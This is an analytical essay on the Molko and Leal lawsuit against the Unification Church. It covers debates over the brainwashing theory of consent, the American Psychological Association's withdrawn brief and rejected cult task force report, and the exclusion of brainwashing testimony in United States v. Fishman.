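David Molko rode to Boonville in a van one Sunday night in January 1979 and had not returned home by Monday. Nine years later, his lawsuit brought the brainwashing theory before the California Supreme Court. The case also raised a problem that Barker's definition of choice had left open, since a guest can reflect, remember and compare, as her definition requires, while his hosts lie to him about what he is choosing.

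Justice Stanley Mosk wrote the majority opinion in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). The case had not gone to trial because the lower courts had given the Unification Church summary judgment, which lets a judge end a case early when no fact that matters is in dispute. Mosk therefore had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Molko and his fellow plaintiff, Tracy Leal, and his account largely follows their sworn testimony.

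### At the bus stop and after

Molko was 27, a new law graduate who had passed the Pennsylvania bar examination and did not know what to do next. He was waiting for a bus in San Francisco on 21 January when two men told him they lived in an "international community" of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner. He asked if they had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner he saw slides of a farm and learned that a van was leaving for it in a few minutes. He said he had nothing with him and would rather think about it. His hosts promised to provide everything, and he gave in. Before leaving he signed a form, and he and the Church later disagreed about whether it named the Church.

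At Boonville, exercises, lectures and discussions filled the day, and a member went with Molko wherever he walked. On Tuesday he asked a member, Bethie Rubenstein, what the group was called. She said it was the Creative Community Project and had no tie to any religious organisation. Later, tired and uneasy, he told the two men that he wanted to go back to the city. They said he was free to take a bus at three in the morning, but urged him to stay for the important things still to come. On Wednesday and Thursday he heard the same lectures, word for word. Rubenstein now named Moon as one source of the group's ideas, alongside Aristotle and Jefferson.

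On Friday 2 February, twelve days after the meeting at the bus stop, Molko asked again who the group was, and a member named Gloria told him he was with the Unification Church. He was confused and angry. The members said that people who had heard bad stories about the Church would not listen if they knew its name first. He agreed to stay and try to work out his confusion. After another five to seven weeks of training, he gave the Church $6,000 and became a formal member.

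Leal was 19 and had finished her first year at San Diego State University. In June 1979, she was changing buses in San Francisco on her way to visit another college when a young woman started talking to her about skiing in Switzerland. Leal asked the woman and her companion if their group was religious, and said she did not want to get involved if it was. They replied that its people came from different religious backgrounds. On her second day at Boonville, she asked a camp director whether the group were the Moonies. He said no, and told her they were a form of Christian group that was keeping quiet about it for a while to avoid frightening people. About two weeks later she asked her recruiters again, and they again said no. They told her the truth 22 days after meeting her.

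She stayed too. By October she was selling flowers on the streets of Los Angeles from seven in the morning until midnight, on 19 days out of 20. Molko's and Leal's parents eventually hired deprogrammers, who abducted them both. Molko and Leal then left the Church and sued it.

Molko and Leal each gave more than one explanation of why they had stayed. Molko wrote in a declaration for the lawsuit that his "spirit of free will had been broken" by isolation and rigid indoctrination. In his deposition, he said that at Boonville he had been thinking about the meaning of his life, was curious, and wanted to know Bethie and Gloria better. Leal described herself as "robot-like" and pretty thoroughly indoctrinated by her fourth day. She also said that she felt completely involved by then, and that large doses of attention, listening and care kept her from leaving. These accounts are compatible, because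 a person who has spent a week with a warm and attentive group might describe it either way, depending on how she felt about the group afterwards.

### Knowledge and capacity

Richard Delgado, a law professor at UCLA, had already argued that recruitment in this order spoils consent. He made the case in *Limits to proselytizing* (1980) and again in *Religious Totalism as Slavery*, a law review article of 1980–81. The argument has five steps:

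1. People consent to something only if they know what it is and are able to judge whether they want it.
2. At the first meeting the recruit can judge but does not know, because the recruiters hide the group's name, its leader and the harder conditions of membership.
3. Over the next days and weeks, isolation, short sleep, poor food, chanting and induced guilt weaken the recruit's judgement.
4. The recruiters release the facts a little at a time, as the recruit becomes less able to assess them.
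5. So the recruit never has both knowledge and capacity at once, and never validly consents.

Delgado's argument does not require the recruit to be unable to think for herself from the start. She is as capable as anyone when she accepts the dinner invitation, and by the end she is well informed. The argument also explains how a recruit could sincerely agree to each step without giving real consent to joining. Molko agreed to a dinner, then to a trip, then several times to stay a few more days, all before anyone asked him about joining a church.

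Whether the argument works for a particular recruit depends on which of two things happens first. Let *K* be the day on which she learns what she is joining, and *L* the day on which her judgement falls below the level that valid consent requires. If *K* comes before *L*, she has *L* − *K* days in which she could agree or refuse in full knowledge. If *L* comes first, she has none, unless her judgement later recovers. The recruiters control *K*, so they can close the gap by waiting. For Molko *K* was day 12 and for Leal it was day 22. Nobody measured *L*. The opinions in the case do contain a good deal about how Molko was thinking at different times:

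| Date | What Molko knew | Signs of how well he could judge |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | A socially concerned community with no religious connection | Asks a direct question; wants time to think about the trip |
| 23 January | The Creative Community Project, not religious | Tired and worried about his life; decides to leave, then changes his mind |
| First week | The same, with Moon as one influence among several | Complains privately about the lectures; threatens to hit a member who is following him |
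| 2 February | The Unification Church | Increasingly disoriented, by his own account; angry, but stays |
| Late February | The same | Believes his parents are agents of Satan; sees them only with members present |
| Early April | The same | Gives $6,000; keeps several thousand more that he has not told the Church about |
| Later | The same | Studies for the California bar examination and sits it |

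Delgado's supporters could point to late February. A man who believes that his parents work for Satan will discount whatever they say, and they were the people most likely to give him the other side. The bar examination is weaker evidence against Delgado than it seems, because someone can be able to learn contract law and still be unable to think clearly about leaving. The money Molko held back is harder to explain. He said he "drew the line", which suggests that in April he could still weigh the Church's wishes against his own interests and decide for himself.

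Delgado's argument also depends on Molko's judgement having stayed impaired. If it recovered at any time while he knew where he was, his staying after that would count as agreement. Two bad weeks at Boonville would therefore not be enough unless the damage lasted or the pressure was constant.

Delgado thought it extremely difficult to decide when such impaired assent is valid, so he proposed avoiding the problem by treating the strictest groups under the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans slavery. Nobody can legally consent to slavery, so a court that found it would not have to ask what the recruit knew or could judge. The court would still have to find slavery, though, and the sociologist Thomas Robbins, who sat with Delgado on a panel published as *Effects of Cult Membership and Activities* (1980–81), doubted that the word could fit groups that so many members left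 of their own accord.

### What six justices decided

Molko filed his suit in July 1980, asking for $1 million. Justice J. Anthony Kline and two colleagues on the Court of Appeal rejected it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Hear Appeal of Suit Accusing Moon's Church of Fraud*, Kline reasoned that if such suits could succeed, any disaffected believer could claim to have been brainwashed, and courts would have to sort true faith from mind control. In October 1988 the California Supreme Court reversed most of that ruling by six votes to one.

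The main claim was fraud. In California a plaintiff must prove that the defendant knowingly misrepresented or hid something, intending the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff justifiably relied on it and suffered harm. For the purposes of its motion, the Church conceded that its members had lied to recruit Molko and Leal, and it did not contest the harm. It argued that the earlier lies no longer mattered because Molko and Leal had not relied on them. Both knew whom they were joining, it said, when they became formal members.

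Molko and Leal answered with the second half of Delgado's argument, saying that by the time they learned the truth, the Church had made them incapable of deciding not to join. Mosk agreed that a jury should hear this. He cited Lifton and Schein among respected authorities who thought that brainwashing exists and is remarkably effective, and other writers who thought that it is a myth or works only alongside physical force. He wrote that the court did not need to settle the controversy, because the disagreement itself showed that there was a question of fact. Using Schein this way was generous to the theory, since Schein had found virtually no conversion among the prisoners of war.

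The plaintiffs' two expert witnesses, Margaret Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson, had both examined Molko and Leal and believed that the Church's techniques had left them unable to use their own will and judgement. The lower courts had excluded this evidence, partly because the plaintiffs said they had joined to satisfy personal concerns, while the experts said the plaintiffs had stayed because of the deception. The counsellor and writer Lowell Streiker (1989), in *Brainwashed or Converted?*, quotes the trial judge's further complaint that the experts "seem to have reasoned backward", from their disapproval of the methods to the conclusion that the plaintiffs were not thinking freely. This objection is serious because, if the only sign that Molko had lost his judgement is that he stayed, the experts have assumed what they were supposed to show.

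Mosk saw no conflict in the evidence, since coercive persuasion is supposed to work by first amplifying a person's worries and then relieving them. But he also wrote that the plaintiffs' own declarations were enough to raise the issue, so the case could go to trial even if the lower courts had been right to exclude Singer and Benson's expert testimony. He declined to consider several other objections to that testimony because the Church had raised them too late. The court therefore never ruled that the experts' theory was sound science, a claim that a brief from psychologists had disputed.

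Streiker accuses the court of endorsing the theory uncritically. He is wrong about the holding but has a point about the reasoning. Mosk left open whether coercive persuasion exists, yet oddly relied on its dangers when he needed a strong public interest to set against religious freedom. Citing an earlier article by Delgado, he said these dangers could include schizophrenia, self-mutilation and suicide.

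### Belief, conduct and the monastery

Under the First Amendment, government may not penalise a religious belief at all, but it may regulate what people do because of their beliefs if its reasons are strong enough. Courts had allowed bans on polygamy and compulsory vaccination on this ground. Molko and Leal argued that the recruiters' lies were secular. Mosk disagreed, because the plaintiffs themselves attributed the lies to a doctrine of "Heavenly Deception", under which a member may lie to give someone the chance to hear Moon's teachings. The Church disavowed any such doctrine at oral argument. Mosk still held that lying to a stranger at a bus stop was conduct, which government could regulate if its reasons were strong enough.

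He reasoned that liability for fraud would lose the Church some converts, but that its members could still worship, preach in the street, raise money and live communally. He called this burden marginal and thought that protecting individuals and families justified it. He also considered whether the state could protect them in a way that burdened religion less, and rejected three proposals because they would burden it more: making brainwashing a crime, letting families deprogramme members by force, and Delgado's proposal to require missionaries to get informed consent before trying to convert anyone.

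*Katz v. Superior Court*, a 1977 case involving the Unification Church, seemed to bar the suit. A California appeals court had refused to let parents take legal custody of adult children who were members, because a judge would have had to decide whether the children's faith was real. Mosk replied that Molko and Leal were former members suing on their own behalf. They accepted that their past beliefs had been sincere, and a verdict for them would not remove anyone from a religion.

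Mosk also had an answer to the comparison with convents that Schein and colleagues had made. He distinguished submitting knowingly to coercive influence, as a novice does on entering a monastery, from undergoing it without knowledge or consent. In Delgado's terms, the novice has both knowledge and capacity when she enters. She may later lose some of her independence, but she agreed to that beforehand. On this view, only the recruit has a complaint, even if both go through exactly the same stages. This is the most useful idea in the opinion because it bases the complaint on the recruiters' lies about what lay ahead, which witnesses can prove, though it does not show that anyone's judgement failed.

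The false imprisonment claim, which only Leal still pursued, failed. She admitted that she could have left at any time and that nobody had restrained or threatened her. She said she stayed because she believed her family would be damned in Hell forever if she left. Mosk ruled that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech. A believer may find such a threat worse than a locked door, but a court that punished it would also have to punish many sermons.

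Molko could still try to recover his $6,000 for undue influence by showing that the Church had abused his trust to get it. Mosk noted that courts had occasionally set aside religious gifts, including a will that left most of an estate to a church rest home whose employees had been the dying person's religious advisers. A claim for emotional distress could also go to the jury.

On the fraud claim, the jury would have had to settle two main factual disputes: whether the forms had shown Molko and Leal whose farm they were visiting, and whether coercive persuasion had left them unable to respond independently when they learned the truth. The court did not decide whether brainwashing is real or had happened to them, and it did not create a right to sue for brainwashing alone.

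### Anderson's dissent

Carl Anderson, an appeals judge sitting in place of an absent justice, agreed about false imprisonment but would have ended the rest of the suit, which is also reported under the other plaintiff's name as *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*. He rejected the fraud claim because Molko and Leal were, in his view, no longer relying on the lies when they joined, and because whatever harm they suffered came from their conversion, which the lies had only made possible. He considered it lawful to convert people without force or threats, however intense the methods.

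Anderson borrowed a test from the legal scholar Robert Shapiro. Suppose a missionary advertises a self-improvement course that turns out to be an effort to win converts. In Shapiro's view, the deception does not ultimately matter if the convert can still evaluate the faith after discovering it, because she can then adopt the belief as her own. Anderson thought Molko and Leal were plainly able to evaluate it. He pointed to the complaints, the threat to hit a member and the decision to talk things over with Gloria. He added that Molko continued to doubt that Moon was the Messiah and told other members so.

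This is good evidence against the picture of a robot, but most of it is weaker against Delgado. Molko's complaints and threats date from his first week, when Delgado would expect Molko's judgement to be fairly sound. His doubts about Moon are stronger evidence, though even Schein's prisoner argued with his cellmates for weeks. Anderson also weighed testimony that points both ways, which a judge is not supposed to do on summary judgment.

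Anderson and Mosk disagreed less than it appears. Shapiro asked whether the convert could still evaluate the commitment once she knew about the deception, which is almost exactly the question Mosk sent to the jury. Anderson's deeper objection was that no court may ask it. The experts' signs of mind control included separation from family, a controlled environment, rewards and punishments, and the suppression of criticism. Anderson found all of these in monasteries and in the Gospels, and concluded that a jury could not tell brainwashing from conversion without judging the religion. He relied on *United States v. Ballard*, a 1944 case about leaders of a religious movement who claimed miraculous healing powers. The US Supreme Court held in that case that jurors may ask whether people sincerely believe their religious claims but not whether the claims are true.

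The danger is real, since jurors who found Moon's teachings absurd might well decide that nobody could freely believe them. But Anderson's position is difficult to hold consistently, because he read the depositions and concluded that the plaintiffs had kept their independent judgement. If the First Amendment forbids a court to find that a convert had lost her judgement, it seems to forbid his finding as well.

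### A foot in the door

Robbins had been criticising Delgado's argument since before the case reached the courts of appeal. In *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, he calls mind control a residual concept, meaning a label for things that look sinister but fit no ordinary legal category. It combines two accusations. One is that recruiters lie, which witnesses can prove and fraud law already covers. The other is that rituals and routines destroy free will, which is very hard to prove and amounts to saying that the member is mentally incompetent. The law also has procedures for deciding incompetence, with hearings and safeguards. Robbins thinks people who speak of mind control get the benefit of both accusations without meeting the standard of proof for either.

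He makes the same complaint about Delgado's argument from consent. Lying gets a recruit to join but does not keep her in the group for months, so the argument has to rest on her lost capacity. This distinction affects which remedies are justified. In *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free*, Delgado (1984) defended deprogramming for members who could not understand or overcome the influences that had led to their commitment. Robbins had already answered that a lack of consent might justify various remedies, but not another treatment without the person's consent, which only real incapacity could justify.

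Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, also questions the timing. He had never heard an estimate of the deception that ran beyond three weeks, and he doubts that anyone can lose the capacity to choose in that time without torture or brutality. Leal was deceived for 22 days, slightly longer than that, and Molko for only twelve. The prisoners studied by Hinkle and Wolff and by Schein were under far harsher pressure, yet in Schein's composite case the cellmates still needed weeks or months. But Schein's prisoner had been resisting from the first day, whereas Molko had no reason to resist because he thought he was on a country holiday with pleasant people.

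Finally, Robbins argues that Boonville was unusual. He says nobody could meet the Hare Krishnas and take them for anything but a religious group. At a Unification workshop he attended in 1974, the lectures were about God from the first day, though the leaders played down the link with Moon. These examples are a fair warning against treating Delgado's sequence as typical of new religions, but they don't help the Church against Molko and Leal, who had been to Boonville. Robbins also told the panel that he had been to very deceptive Moonie workshops at Yale, so the deception was not confined to California.

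### Would the lies have been enough?

If a jury had decided that Molko's judgement was sound on 2 February, he would probably have lost on his membership and his gift, because he agreed to both long after he knew the truth. The first twelve days were different, because he had agreed to visit a community with no religious connection. Leal had said outright that she did not want to get involved with a religious group. Neither of them consented to religious instruction by the Unification Church, and this is clear without any theory of the mind. Deception at entry is a defect of consent in its own right. It differs from overridden agreement because the person's judgement works normally on false information, and accurate information can repair the defect.

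Damages for two or three weeks of wasted time would presumably have been small, and the court did not say whether it would have allowed such a claim by itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reported that Leal's father, who was also her lawyer, told newspapers after the ruling that it meant only that people "cannot be fraudulent in their recruiting practices". That rule is simpler than Mosk's, which covered lies that led people into coercive persuasion.

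The truth may also come too late to repair everything, even for someone who can still think clearly. A woman might go out with a man because he says he is single, and learn that he is married a year later, when she already loves him. Whether she leaves or stays, the decision is hers. But he cannot claim that her staying makes up for the lie, because she would never have begun to love him if he had told her the truth. Molko found Bethie and Gloria "fascinating, intelligent – a joy to be with", and he got to know them during days he says he would not have spent with the Church. Leal had three weeks of praise and affection before she heard the Church's name.

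Affection for the members did not make Molko and Leal prisoners, any more than loving a spouse makes someone a prisoner of his marriage, to use Robbins's comparison. But the recruiters had won that affection by lying, and they benefited from it when they told the truth. They explained that people who knew the group's name first would not listen. Under Mosk's definition, reliance depends partly on whether the person would have entered the transaction without the lie, and on that part Molko and Leal had a plausible case without any claim of brainwashing. Anderson would have replied that the lie must also be the immediate cause, and that weeks of new experience had separated it from their decision to join. Barker and Galanter found that most guests at such workshops went home, so the affection was not enough to hold everybody.

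The plaintiffs instead argued that they had lost the ability to choose, which was the hardest thing to prove. The Church appealed to the US Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal without comment in May 1989, and the suit stood, as the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Against Moon's Church Stands* reported. Almost nine years had passed since Molko filed it. The reported decisions end there, and none contains a finding on whether Molko or Leal could have said no.

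## The American Psychological Association and the exclusion of brainwashing testimony

The brief that disputed Singer's theory before the California Supreme Court originally carried the name of the American Psychological Association, which then had more than 60,000 members. Less than seven weeks later, the Association asked the court to remove its name. In May 1987 it also rejected a report on cults by a task force that Singer had led. These decisions were narrower than a declaration that brainwashing is unscientific, although scholars and lawyers have cited them as proof that American psychologists made one.

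### Two boards

The Association's directors decided whether it should take part in lawsuits, while a separate Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology (the ethics board) set up the task force and judged its work. In *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, the Italian psychologists Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000) quote the July 1983 memorandum that proposed the task force. In the memorandum, the board's staff wrote that psychologists had examined brainwashing and coercive persuasion less closely than other techniques. They named the Unification Church and the Church of Scientology among the groups using such techniques, and asked whether some people needed protection from them.

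Singer chaired a task force of six that included Michael Langone and Louis Jolyon West, a psychiatrist at UCLA. The ethics board received their draft at a meeting that ended on 2 November 1986. Thomas (1986), an official of the board, told the task force in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* that most board members thought it a good report, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope. Because the subject was so important, the board would send the draft to outside reviewers and discuss it again in May.

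Meanwhile, the Association's lawyers had told the directors about the Molko case. The directors voted on 5 February 1987 to take part as a friend of the court, an outsider who offers the judges an argument, and filed a brief five days later. So the Association publicly condemned the brainwashing theory while its ethics board was waiting for reviews of a report that defended the theory.

The American Psychological Association told the court in its motion to withdraw, dated 27 March, that its directors had since learned of the task force and now thought it "premature" to endorse the brief. It added that it was not endorsing the opposite view and might later agree with the brief. According to Dort Bigg's memorandum of July 1989, an internal history of the affair, the directors had received calls and letters from both sides and voted narrowly to withdraw, for reasons "procedural as opposed to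 substantive". Richard Ofshe, a sociologist who often testified alongside Singer, claimed that someone had slipped the brief past the Association's normal procedures over its lawyers' objections, but Bigg denied this.

The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence for either side. The directors no longer endorsed the brief after March 1987, but they had not found it mistaken.

### Beggars and muggers

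The brief is stronger than this history suggests. The American Psychological Association (1987) and 23 scholars, among them Barker, Richardson and Robbins, argued first that nobody can observe free will, so no scientist can measure whether someone has lost it. But a scientist can observe how far a situation narrows what people do. A few people give a little to a healthy-looking beggar and most walk on, whereas most people hand over their money when a mugger holds a knife to their throat. By this measure, armed mugging is very coercive and begging is hardly coercive. The Unification workshops were hardly coercive either, because about nine in ten guests went home without joining. Singer had accepted in an earlier case that these joining rates were broadly correct.

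This definition counts some uncoerced choices as coerced and misses some real coercion. If a shop hands out free ice cream on a hot day and nearly everyone takes one, people's behaviour has narrowed about as much as it does under the knife, yet nobody has been coerced. Now suppose a blackmailer sends the same letter to 1,000 strangers, threatening to expose their affairs. Nine hundred have nothing to hide and throw it away, and 100 pay. By this definition, the letter is on average no more coercive than the workshop, but the blackmailer did coerce the 100 who paid.

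The signatories partly foresaw the second difficulty. They conceded that an expert might identify a kind of person who typically joins after a workshop, and might then be able to call the workshop coercive for people of that kind. Singer and her fellow expert Samuel Benson had not tried to identify such a group. The signatories added that even if the two had succeeded, the shared trait might be a desire for community, which could make joining quite rational.

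The signatories' criticism of Singer's methods is harder to answer. She relied on interviews with about 260 former members of the Unification Church and with families. Most of the former members had left because someone abducted them. She had no written record of most of the interviews and had published no statistical breakdown of them. She also had not compared these former members with members who left unaided or with guests who never joined. The signatories said this was like asking only divorced people about marriage. The distress she found might have begun before the person joined, or come from an unhappy family, from deprogramming, or from the strain of returning to ordinary life.

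They went too far, though, when they wrote that "all serious scholars in the field" had rejected the two experts' methods, because the Association's ethics board had recently chosen one of those experts to lead its own inquiry.

### What the task force wrote

In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) wrote about three kinds of organisation: religious cults, psychotherapy cults, and large commercial training courses such as est and Lifespring. They worked from the planning committee's assumption that deceptive and indirect techniques limit people's freedom by removing alternatives, by making people misjudge them, or by making people see fewer than there are. A person under such influence can make a harmful decision and believe it is voluntary. This assumption covers simple lies, like those told to Molko, as well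 as overridden agreement.

The task force defined a totalist cult as a group that shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing and uses unethically manipulative techniques to advance its leaders' goals, to the actual or possible detriment of members, families or the community. Cults therefore manipulate people and put them at risk by definition, so the factual question is which groups are cults. The task force did little to answer that question. It estimated that the United States had about 3,000 cultic groups and that at least ten million Americans had passed through one in the previous fifteen years or so.

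Their evidence of harm included the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978, beatings of children, and the case of a lawyer bitten by a rattlesnake that members of the group Synanon had put in his mailbox. They also reviewed psychological research, which had mixed results. Galanter found that 36 per cent of 66 former Unification Church members reported serious emotional problems after leaving. But a study of 42 Hare Krishna members in Melbourne found all their test scores within the normal range, and other researchers reported that members felt better after joining.

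Singer and colleagues acknowledged that every one of these studies had serious flaws, and that no reliable figures existed for comparing harm in cults with harm in ordinary society. They suggested drawing ten or fifteen groups at random and studying each in depth, which would have been an advance. They thought they could confidently conclude only that "a large variety of people join diverse groups for many reasons" and that the groups affect them differently. But they then said that considerable numbers join largely because they are vulnerable to manipulation, and that a significant percentage are clearly harmed. Their evidence showed that some people had been harmed, but it did not establish what percentage were, or that people joined because of the techniques.

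The chapter on psychotherapy is better. At the Center for Feeling Therapy in Los Angeles, about 350 patients lived near one another for roughly ten years. California's licensing authorities alleged that therapists there beat patients, had sex with them and told them to give up their children. More than 100 former patients complained, and civil suits had already settled for over six million dollars. Therapists owe their patients a duty that missionaries do not owe strangers, so the authorities could pursue these therapists without first proving that anyone's will had been overcome.

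The task force also proposed a way to classify influence, which deserved more attention than it received. They put techniques on a scale from gentle reflection at one end to physical punishment and forced confession at the other. The first half of the scale respects the person's choice, and the second half aims at compliance. They then asked whose goals the influence serves:

| | Serves the influencer's goals | Serves the other person's goals |
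|---|---|---|
| Respects choice | Inspirational | Self-development |
| Seeks compliance | Exploitative | Caretaker |

A priest who asks a young man to give up his career for the Church, and leaves him free to refuse, falls under "inspirational", which the task force considered nearly always ethical. Singer and her colleagues therefore accepted that a commitment can be a person's own even when it benefits whoever cultivated it, and they objected instead to the lower left-hand box.

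It is often hard to tell whether someone is a caretaker or an exploiter. A Unification Church member who hid the church's name from a stranger to save the stranger's soul would have called himself a caretaker, but a year later the stranger might call the same act exploitation.

### The reviews

Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, sent the ethics board his review on 18 February 1987. He complained that the task force had not defined what it was investigating. Psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion, honest or deceptive, he wrote: "We just don't know, and we should admit it." The stories about satanic cults reminded him of the *National Enquirer*. He said that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept, explained nothing, and should be dropped from psychologists' vocabulary. He tended to agree that the leaders of the groups in question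 were dishonest but was not sure that psychological theory could support that judgement. He thought psychologists would do better to deal with abuses by their own profession first.

Jeffrey Fisher, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, replied on 2 March with about thirty comments on particular pages. He thought the task force faced an extremely difficult job because "no good, hard data exist", but he found the draft biased and unscientific in tone, and parts of the history struck him as "hysterical ramblings". He pointed out that defining a cult in a certain way does not show that any actual group fits the definition, so someone has to check each group. He said no data supported the claim that a significant percentage of members are clearly harmed. He also asked who was to say what counts as exploitation, which is a fair question about the table above, and noted that the task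 force had no social psychologist with expertise in social influence.

Fisher's main objection was that there were no good data. If so, the task force could not show that cults commonly control people's minds, but nobody else could show that they never do. Beit-Hallahmi came closer to rejecting the theory outright, but his complaint that the word "brainwashing" explains nothing is not evidence against a clearly stated claim.

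On 11 May the ethics board sent the task force a memorandum, *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), rejecting its report. The board said the report lacked the "scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". Two board members and the two outsiders had independently found significant deficiencies in it. The board asked the task force members not to circulate the report without saying that the board had found it unacceptable, and not to use their appointment to suggest that the Association agreed with them. It added that, after much consideration, it did not believe it had "sufficient information available to guide us in taking a position on this issue".

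Singer later complained that the board had judged a provisional draft. Thomas had indeed told the task force in December to keep working, and had said the board would decide in the spring how to finalise the report. The draft still had dates written as "19xx" and a gap where a list of lawsuits belonged. But Thomas also called the draft final except for its references, and the reviewers objected mainly to its evidence and reasoning. A few more months might have improved the tone but would not have produced the missing data.

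### The dispute over "this issue"

Ten years later, European scholars were arguing about the last substantive sentence of the memorandum. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian scholar who directs CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, had told a German parliamentary commission that in 1987 the Association rejected brainwashing theories about new religious movements as unscientific. Thomas Gandow, a Lutheran pastor in Berlin, accused him of lying.

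In *Liar, Liar*, Introvigne defends his statement with two documents. In the Molko brief, the Association said that scientists did not accept the theory, and it never withdrew that claim on the merits. In its May memorandum, it found that the task force's report lacked scientific rigour. Introvigne argues that, since the report was a faithful and comprehensive statement of the theory, rejecting the report meant rejecting the theory. He also quotes an internal reviewer, Catherine Grady, who could not tell the alleged techniques apart from those of advertisers, elementary schools, mainstream churches and Weight Watchers.

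He then has to explain the sentence about insufficient information, which he does by elimination. He argues that "this issue" cannot be the report, because the board had just taken a position on it, or the brainwashing theory, because the enclosed reviews had attacked it. He concludes that it must be the wider problem of unethical behaviour and misrepresentation in persuasion.

Amitrani and Di Marzio reply, citing the 1983 memorandum, that the ethics board had asked the task force to study coercive psychological techniques in religious groups and training courses. When the board later said that it could not take a position on "this issue," they argue, it most naturally meant that subject. They conclude that the Association rejected the report without taking a position on the theory.

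Their argument is stronger. Introvigne's second step assumes what he needs to prove, that finding the case for a theory inadequate is the same as taking a position against the theory. A teacher who marks a student's proof wrong has not said that the theorem is false. If the board had meant to condemn the theory, it would have been odd to tell the theory's longtime advocates that the board lacked the information to take a position. The directors had told the court that endorsing the brief was premature. When the Molko case reached the US Supreme Court, the Association's lawyer suggested joining it again. Bigg records that the staff did not put this to the directors because of the budget and other pressing business. Introvigne himself says that the Association has no continuing policy on brainwashing.

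Amitrani and Di Marzio, in turn, claim too much about a 1990 resolution by the leaders of the Association's division for psychologists of religion. In it, the leaders stated that there was no consensus that enough research existed to equate "undue non-physical persuasion" with the typical practices of religious groups. Amitrani and Di Marzio read this as an acknowledgement that such persuasion exists. But the leaders could mention such persuasion without accepting that it exists, just as someone can deny that there is good evidence for ghosts in a particular house without accepting that there are ghosts elsewhere.

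### The trial of Steven Fishman

The distinction mattered in 1990, when a federal judge in San Francisco had to decide whether a jury could hear the brainwashing theory. Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud. They said that between 1983 and 1988 he had cheated courts out of money and securities meant for shareholders in class-action lawsuits. Fishman pleaded insanity and said that brainwashing by the Church of Scientology had contributed to his state of mind. He claimed to have been a member since 1979, but the government said he joined in 1986, after most of the frauds.

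Jensen (1990), in *United States v. Fishman*, describes the two experts' proposed testimony. Singer, who had examined Fishman, would testify that he was extremely suggestible, compulsive and eccentric before he met any Scientologists, and that after their influence techniques combined with his condition, he lived in a delusional reality for at least five years. Ofshe would testify that the Church had used a long programme of influence to make Fishman believe that the fraud was not wrong, and that he had been little more than its clerk or fall guy.

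The legal test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Under *Frye*, the side offering an expert must show that the scientific theory behind the testimony is generally accepted in its field. A later case added that the expert must be qualified, the subject must be suitable for expert testimony, and the testimony must be more helpful to the jury than prejudicial.

Judge Jensen had an unusually full record. Fishman's lawyers had filed declarations and letters from reputable psychologists and sociologists who agreed with Singer and Ofshe, and the government had filed an equal number from reputable people who disagreed. Singer had also written an entry that discussed cults for the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference, which Jensen accepted as evidence of her standing but not of her theory's acceptance. Two years earlier, in *Kropinski*, a suit over transcendental meditation, a federal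 appeals court had ruled that a trial judge was wrong to let Singer testify, because the plaintiff had offered no evidence that her theory had a significant following. The record in that case was incomplete, so Jensen considered the question afresh.

Jensen gave most weight to the professional associations. Neither the American Psychological Association nor the American Sociological Association had endorsed the theory. The latter had joined a brief against it in 1989 but withdrew after protests from members including Ofshe. Jensen borrowed the comparison between a beggar and a mugger from the Molko briefs and wrote that scientists generally agree that an armed mugger can overcome an ordinary person's will, but do not agree that anyone can do so without force, or on how to measure it.

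He was less careful with the psychologists' documents. He dated the rejection of the task force report to October 1988, seventeen months too late. He said the Association had found that the studies behind the report lacked methodological rigour, which is close to Bigg's 1989 summary but not to the ethics board's memorandum. He also did not mention that the board had declined to take a position because it lacked information.

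The judge would probably have reached the same result if he had quoted that sentence. Fishman needed to show that the theory was generally accepted, and a professional body that says it does not know enough to judge a theory has not accepted it. The even split in the declarations also hurt Fishman's case, because under this test testimony is excluded when opinion is evenly divided. But the split also counts against the 1987 brief, whose signatories had told the California court that the scientific community had repudiated the theory.

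Jensen rejected one of the government's arguments, that Lifton and Schein considered extreme force or physical coercion essential to thought reform. He quoted Schein's own extension of the model beyond prisons, but he also cited Lifton's later doubts about taking the problem of cults to court. Introvigne says Jensen accepted that critics of cults were misquoting and misusing Lifton, which is stronger than anything in the opinion.

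Jensen excluded Ofshe's testimony completely, on the grounds that Ofshe was a sociologist who could not diagnose a defendant, that his account of Scientology was likely to mislead the jury, and that the theory behind it lacked general acceptance. Singer could still testify about her examination of Fishman, what he had told her about Scientology, and whether she thought he had a mental defect at the time. But she could not use thought reform to explain any such defect.

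She also could not say that he had lost control of his will. Since 1984 federal law had limited the insanity defence to people whose severe mental illness kept them from understanding what they were doing or that it was wrong. A defendant who knew that fraud was wrong but felt unable to refuse his church would have had no insanity defence, even if psychologists had all accepted brainwashing. Fishman's lawyers therefore argued that the Church had affected his understanding. They also argued that he lacked the specific intent to commit fraud, but their only evidence for this was the testimony Jensen had excluded.

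### Unproven, inadmissible and false

A theory is unproven when the evidence so far is too weak to establish it, which was roughly the ethics board's view of the task force's case. A ruling that a theory is inadmissible bars experts from explaining it to a jury. Under *Frye*, the judge decides whether enough of the relevant experts accept the theory, not whether it is true, and expert opinion can be wrong. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move would have failed the test in 1923, because most geologists thought it was wrong. For decades American courts admitted testimony that matched bite marks to a suspect's teeth, a method that later research discredited.

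Barker's count disproved the claim that nobody can resist a Unification workshop. Singer wanted to make a different claim about Molko or Fishman, that influence without force can sometimes disable a particular person's judgement. Refuting that would take a different kind of study. Researchers could test how well guests can state and weigh the reasons against joining, before the workshop and at its end, and do the same with similar people who spent the week elsewhere. If the guests who joined got no worse at this than the people who spent the week elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against Singer's theory. Neither side in *Fishman* had such a study.

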